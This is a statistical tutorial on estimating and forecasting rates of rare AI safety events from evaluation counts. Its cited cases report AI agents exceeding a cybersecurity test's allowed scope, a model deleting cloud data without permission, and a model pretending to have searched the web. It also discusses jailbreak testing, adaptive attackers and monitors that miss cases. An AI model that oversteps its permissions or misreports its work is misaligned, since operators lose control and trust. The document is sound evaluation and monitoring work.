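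The model has long been used to study accidents. The usual assumption is that each person's number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean that differs from person to person. In *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, Bates and Neyman credit this assumption to Newbold and to Greenwood and Yule's *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920).

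Epidemiologists use the same distribution for the number of people one patient infects. *Inferencing superspreading potential using zero-truncated negative binomial model* gives its variance as R(1 + R/k), where R is the mean number of infections. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* explains that a few superspreaders cause most of the transmission when k is small enough, and that the count is close to Poisson when k is large.

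A negative binomial count can also arise when every period starts with the same rate and each event raises the rate of later ones by a fixed amount. This could happen if each success with a new jailbreak led more people to try it. We therefore can't tell from the count alone why the events cluster, but the best response depends on the cause. If some periods are dangerous from the start, the developer should look for what they have in common, such as a broken filter. Reacting quickly to the first event is more important if events lead to more events.

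The chance of an event also depends on how long the cause lasts. Suppose λ has a mean of 1 per day and a shape of 0.1. If λ takes a new, independent value each day, the chance of at least one event in 30 days is 1 − 0.787^30, or 99.9%. If a single value lasts the whole month, the mean for the month is 30 with the same shape, and the chance is only 43%. A fault that a developer fixes within hours is closer to the first case, and a weakness that lasts until the next model is closer to the second.

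### Clustering in a real set of tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, each by an AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own. It lists 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed. Counting each action as an event gives a mean of 0.156 events per run. If the events followed a Poisson distribution with that mean, about 18 of the 122 runs (14.4%) would have at least one, but the 19 actions occurred in 10 runs.

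A difference between models explains part of the gap. AISI tested seven models, and only two of them took any of the 19 actions.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with at least one | Expected from a Poisson count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each model its own mean reduces the expected number of affected runs from about 18 to 16, only about a fifth of the way to the observed 10. Most of the clustering is therefore within the runs of Mythos 5. If its 17 actions had been spread independently over its 43 runs, the chance of their falling in nine or fewer runs would have been about 1 in 2,800.

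AISI says the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent and were not separate incidents. It also says that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. Later agents also found and used things an earlier agent had left behind, so one run could affect another.

Ten of the 122 runs included at least one such action, which gives an estimated 8.2% chance that a new run with the same mix of models would include one. This estimate is more reasonable than the 14.4% calculated from the mean number of actions, but the usual binomial interval around it would probably be too narrow because some runs influenced others. A negative binomial distribution that matches both the mean and the share of runs without an action has a shape parameter of about 0.08, close to the 0.1 in the example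 above. Ten affected runs from two models are too few to estimate this parameter well.

None of these rates applies to public use, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### When the rate itself changes

The random-λ model assumes that future periods will have the same mixture of good and bad as past ones. An update to the AI model can break this assumption. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. A rate measured on one of those earlier models would have been too low for Astra in the same simulations. However, a developer knows when an update is coming and can measure the new rate before release.

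Attackers who adapt are harder to allow for. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to double that probability on the next attempt. By the tenth attempt it is 0.512, and the chance of at least one success in ten is 72%. Assuming the first-attempt rate for all ten attempts would give 1%. Evaluators could reduce this error by letting human or automated attackers respond to refusals during the test and measuring how often a whole series succeeds. The result would still hold only for the methods those attackers used.

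New techniques can also change the rate for everyone. Suppose a test correctly finds that 1 attempt in a million leads to an event. Over 100,000 attempts, the expected number of events, λ, is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. Someone then publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and 1 attempt in 10,000 uses it. This adds 5 to λ, making it 5.1, and the chance of at least one event rises to 99.4% if the attempts are independent.

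Correcting for dependence would have made the forecast worse. With the old mean and a shape of 0.1, the negative binomial count gives a 6.7% chance of at least one event, which is further from 99.4% than the Poisson figure. Using the old expected count as an upper limit would still have capped the chance at 10%. All these calculations need the mean rate for future traffic, which can't be estimated from past events when attackers later use a new technique.

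## A complete estimate and how to check it

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind its chatbot. On each of 20 days, an evaluator draws 10,000 prompts at random from the day's traffic and samples one reply to each from the new model. A judge flags suspicious replies, and reviewers check the flags by hand. They confirm 6 events in the 200,000 attempts, and for simplicity we assume that the judge missed none. The company then plans a two-day trial release in which the new model will answer 10,000 randomly chosen prompts a day. It wants to know the chance of at least one event in those 20,000 attempts.

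### From six events to a chance

The table starts from the 95% Poisson interval for a count of 6. Dividing each number by 200,000 gives the mean rate, multiplying that rate by 20,000 gives λ, and 1 − e^(−λ) gives the chance of at least one event.

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per 200,000 attempts | 2.20 | 6 | 13.06 |
| Mean rate | 0.000011 | 0.00003 | 0.000065 |
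| Expected count in the trial, λ | 0.22 | 0.6 | 1.31 |
| Chance of at least one event | 20% | 45% | 73% |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of events. The Poisson approximation adds negligible error here because every attempt used a new random prompt and the mean rate is tiny. An imperfect judge would matter a little more. If it caught only 90% of events, λ would be 0.67 and the chance would be 49%.

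### Averaging over the uncertainty in the rate

Sometimes an evaluator needs a single figure that accounts for uncertainty in the rate. They can get one by assigning a probability to each possible mean rate r and averaging the chance of the event over those rates, weighted by their probabilities.

A common prior for a Poisson rate r is the Jeffreys prior, which has a density proportional to r^(−1/2). The probability of x events in n attempts is proportional to r^x · e^(−nr). Multiplying the two gives a posterior density proportional to r^(x−1/2) · e^(−nr), which is a gamma distribution with shape x + 1/2 and mean (x + 1/2)/n.

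If the rate is r, the chance of no event in N further attempts is e^(−Nr). Its average over the gamma distribution is

∫ r^(x−1/2) e^(−(n+N)r) dr / ∫ r^(x−1/2) e^(−nr) dr,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The top integral equals Γ(x + 1/2)/(n + N)^(x+1/2), and the bottom one is the same with n in place of n + N. The gamma functions cancel, so

chance of no event = (n/(n + N))^(x + 1/2).

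In the invented case this is (10/11)^6.5, or 0.538, and the chance of at least one event is 46%. This is close to 45% because two adjustments nearly cancel. The prior adds half an event to the count, which raises λ to 0.65 and the chance to 48%. Averaging over an uncertain rate then lowers the chance to 46%, for the same convexity reason as with repeated prompts.

The same calculation gives a negative binomial distribution for the number of events. The chance of exactly one event is 32%, of two 11%, and of three or more 3.5%. The evaluator should still report the range from 20% to 73%, because the single figure doesn't show how much it could change with more testing.

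Williams and colleagues add the same half event when they forecast rates for OpenAI's models, using (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K events in N attempts. Without it, a test with no events would produce a forecast of zero.

### Six events from three users

Now suppose the six prompts came from three users, each of whom sent two within a few minutes. The evaluator should then count affected users rather than prompts. Three in 200,000 attempts gives an expected 0.3 affected users in the trial and a 26% chance of at least one, instead of 45%. The limits on that chance are 6% and 58%, and averaging over the uncertainty gives 28%. The expected number of harmful outputs is still 0.6, because each affected user would get two on average.

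This works because the test and the trial both take 10,000 random prompts a day from the same traffic. A full release would need a different calculation, because a sparse sample hides clustering. If a user had five events in the full traffic and the test sampled 1 attempt in 10, there would be a 92% chance that the sample included at most one of those events. The number of affected users in the sample therefore can't simply be scaled up to all traffic.

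### No events and a much larger deployment

Suppose instead that a test of 50,000 attempts finds no events and the company expects two million attempts after release. The formula gives the chance of at least one event after release as 1 − (1/41)^(1/2), or 84%. The Jeffreys prior is one of several reasonable choices. A flat prior, which gives every rate the same density, changes the exponent from x + 1/2 to x + 1, and a prior proportional to 1/r changes it to x.

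| Prior | 6 events in 200,000, then 20,000 attempts | No events in 50,000, then 2 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 44% | 0% |
| Jeffreys | 46% | 84% |
| Flat | 49% | 98% |

The choice of prior makes little difference with six events and a small trial, but it determines the answer with no events and a large deployment. The 0% is only a limiting value, because the 1/r prior doesn't give a valid distribution when there are no events. By the rule of three, the data alone are consistent with any λ up to 120.

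A better prior could come from an earlier model. If that model had produced 1 event in a million attempts, and the evaluator assumed that the new model had the same rate, the combined data would give a chance of 80%, but that assumes what the test was supposed to find out. With only 500 attempts to come, the chance would be 0.5% under the Jeffreys prior and 1% under the flat one, a difference that would affect few decisions.

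### Checking for clusters

If events are independent and each day has the same number of attempts, the daily counts should have a variance close to their mean. The usual test adds up (c_j − c̄)²/c̄ over all days, where c_j is the count on day j and c̄ is the mean count. It compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are days.

This comparison is unreliable when most days have no events, but it has an easy exact version. For a fixed number of events, the test statistic depends only on how many pairs of events fall on the same day. Six events form 15 pairs. If each event is equally likely to fall on any of the 20 days, the probabilities are as follows.

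| Pairs of events on the same day | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 or more | 4.6% |

One day with two events is therefore no cause for concern. In the version with three users, three days would have two events each. That makes three pairs, and the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if events are independent) would be 0.046. The chi-squared approximation would give about 0.02.

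Six events are too few for this test to be reassuring. If the daily rate were drawn anew each day from a gamma distribution, and the variance of the daily count were twice its mean, the chance of at least one event in the two-day trial would be 34% instead of 45%. With six events, the test would detect this clustering only 46% of the time. With ten times as many events and the same relative variation in the daily rate, the variance would be 11 times the mean, and the test would almost always detect the clustering.

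Grouping events by account is much more sensitive. If 20,000 accounts are equally active, the expected number of pairs from the same account is 15/20,000, so even one such pair is strong evidence of clustering. If some accounts are busier, the expected number is 15 times the sum of the squared traffic shares. An account with 10% of the traffic would contribute 0.15. The evaluator should also read the prompts, because events from different accounts can still share a cause.

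Privacy rules can prevent this check. Williams and colleagues worked with conversations from which OpenAI had already removed account identifiers. An evaluator who must also work without account identifiers could first replace each one with a random label.

They did compare rates from week to week. Rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks. A Poisson interval from a single week would therefore often be too narrow to predict the rates in later weeks.

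### Forecasting data that the estimate did not use

The evaluator can also estimate the rate from part of the test data and use it to forecast the rest. Splitting the data by date is better than splitting it at random, because a random split spreads the effects of a temporary problem, such as a broken filter, over both parts.

In the invented case, suppose 4 of the 6 events fell in the first 15 days. The forecast for the last five days then has a mean of 4.5 × 50,000/150,000, or 1.5 events, and gives a 96% chance of 4 or fewer. The observed count of 2 fits well. But with so few events, the check can detect only large changes in the rate. The count would have contradicted the forecast only if it had reached 5, which is nearly four times the rate of the first 15 days.

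An evaluator with forecasts for many kinds of event can learn more by scoring them together. Williams and colleagues score a forecast rate p against K events in N attempts with

−(K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)),

where a lower score is better. An evaluator who forecasts a rate of zero and then sees one event gets an infinitely bad score. It also helps to score a simple alternative, such as assuming that the previous model's rate will continue, because a method that can't beat it adds little.

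### Comparing the forecast with what happened

After the trial, the evaluator can test whether the rate has changed. If it hasn't, each event is equally likely to have come from any of the 220,000 attempts in the test and trial combined, so the chance that it came from the trial is 20,000/220,000, or 1/11. Given the total number of events, the number in the trial then follows a binomial distribution with that probability. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, credit this exact binomial test to Przyborowski and Wilenski (1940).

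| Events in the trial | Probability of this many or more if the rate is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0.9% |

These are also the forecast probabilities under a flat prior, so the 49% matches the figure in the table of priors. To see why, suppose events are assigned one at a time to the trial or the test. At least k of the first k + 6 events belong to the trial exactly when at least k trial events come before the seventh test event. The number of trial events before the seventh test event has the same negative binomial distribution as the flat-prior forecast.

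With this test, three events in the trial would be reasonable evidence of a higher rate. But the trial would produce three or more events only 27% of the time if the rate had tripled, and 94% of the time if it had risen tenfold. If the company kept counting until the new model had answered 200,000 prompts, it would detect a tripling 79% of the time.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose a test that is more likely to detect a real difference. They calculate the standardised difference between the two rates, then add up the probabilities of all pairs of counts with a difference at least as large, using a common rate estimated from both samples. For 0 events against 3 in samples of equal size, their p-value is 0.088, compared with 0.25 for the exact test. Their test's false-alarm rate occasionally exceeds the chosen level, though by very little. That seems acceptable for monitoring a release,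 where overlooking an increase is usually worse than investigating a false alarm.

The statistics language R has a standard function for the exact test, described in R Documentation's *poisson.test*. Users should check which two-sided p-value they are getting. In an example from Fay (2026), in *exactci*, which compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000, the function gives 0.042. Doubling the smaller one-sided probability, as Krishnamoorthy and Thomson do, gives 0.061, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

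### How OpenAI's forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison for GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what the released model had done. Twelve forecasts were too low, seven were too high, and one matched to the precision reported. For extremist content, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000 turns and the observed rate was 4.6. The chance of at least one occurrence in 20,000 turns is 23% at the forecast rate and 60% at the observed rate.

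The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. At the observed rate, the chance of at least one case in 20,000 turns was nearly 100%, compared with 29% at the forecast rate.

On average, the forecasts also scored slightly worse than the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, though they scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the smaller error in eight. They were therefore most useful when rates had changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

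An exact test can show that the forecast and the outcome differ by more than chance, but not why. To find the reason, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the prompts from its own deployment and regenerated its replies in the test environment. Since the model and the prompts were the same, any difference from the observed rates had to come from the environment. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect test environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

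They also searched the released model's conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on their list, and found none. They assumed the search would detect any behaviour that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 samples. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times in those samples has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times, so under that assumption the search could rule out new behaviours with rates above about 2.9 per 100,000. A behaviour just below that limit would still have a 44% chance of appearing at least once in 20,000 attempts.

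### Using rates that developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a count and a denominator. OpenAI had the model continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. In these cases the model exceeded its instructions rather than being jailbroken, but the arithmetic is the same. Over 1,000 similar tasks, the expected number of flags, λ, is 0.63 and the chance of at least one is 47%, with limits of 35% and 58%.

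GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, so Astra's lower count is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts are dependent because both models ran the same tasks, but any task that the monitor flagged for both would only strengthen this result.

The count can be used to forecast flags on similar tasks inside OpenAI, if the tasks are independent of one another, but not to forecast flags for customers. OpenAI warns against using it as a direct measure of safety outside the company. The number of flags may also differ from the number of real events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor for the earlier model caught 97.6% of known serious cases in repeated runs on 21 examples. But when OpenAI removed a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases of that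 type as serious. If Astra's monitor missed half of the real cases and all 34 flags were correct, λ for 1,000 tasks would be 1.25 and the chance 71%.

Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level. For a million more tasks, the predictive formula gives a 77% chance of at least one such flag with the Jeffreys prior and 95% with a flat prior. These figures come mostly from the priors, so they aren't evidence that such behaviour will occur.

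For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be flagged as potential harassment. Over 1,000 turns, λ is 0.56 and the chance of at least one flagged turn is 43%. Calculating an interval requires the number of events or turns as well as the percentage. The figure describes the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, so the rate that users experience should be lower. But the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 1.7, and an error of the same size here would raise the chance to 62%.

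*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of count, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found by people paid to look for jailbreaks in Anthropic's filters. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The testers found one such attack in about 198,000 queries against the newest system, and 13 in 695,000 against an older one.

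For another 198,000 queries from similar testers, λ is 1 and the chance of at least one discovery is 63%. Using the 95% interval for a count of one, that chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.6%. The exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.15 for the improvement over the older system, so the lower rate could easily be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments during the series of tests, which makes the comparison even less certain.

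Multiplying this discovery rate by the number of public queries would be a mistake, because most users aren't looking for jailbreaks. The testers' queries also weren't independent, since people refine an attack over many attempts and can reuse it once it works. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest system flagged 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic for refusal, but this rate doesn't measure how often harmful outputs get past the filter.

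### What a report should include

For readers to redo the calculation, a report should include:

- the definition of an event, the judge's error rates, and how many flags reviewers checked and confirmed
- what counts as one attempt, and how many outputs the evaluator sampled for each prompt
- the population of prompts, the dates, any exclusions and the sampling method
- the model version, its settings and the active safeguards
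- the number of events and the number of attempts, with the traffic share of each group if the rate is a weighted average
- how many different users, prompts and days the events came from
- the number of attempts in the forecast period and the reason for expecting that number
- the prior, the method for the interval and any correction for clustering
- the date when the evaluator fixed the forecast, and all later changes

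Even careful publications omit some of this information. Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000 turns but give their sample sizes in conversations. For GPT-5, they report 0.1 extremism events per 100,000 turns and a sample of about 200,000 conversations. One event in 200,000 turns would be a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so they must have scored more than 200,000 turns. Without the exact number of turns, readers can't recover the counts needed for an exact test.

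But their record of changes is unusually complete. They had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns, and after seeing the results they found the correct figure was 267.7. The error had favoured their method, and correcting it raised the p-value for their main hypothesis, that the forecasts would beat the previous model's rates, from 0.20 to 0.66.
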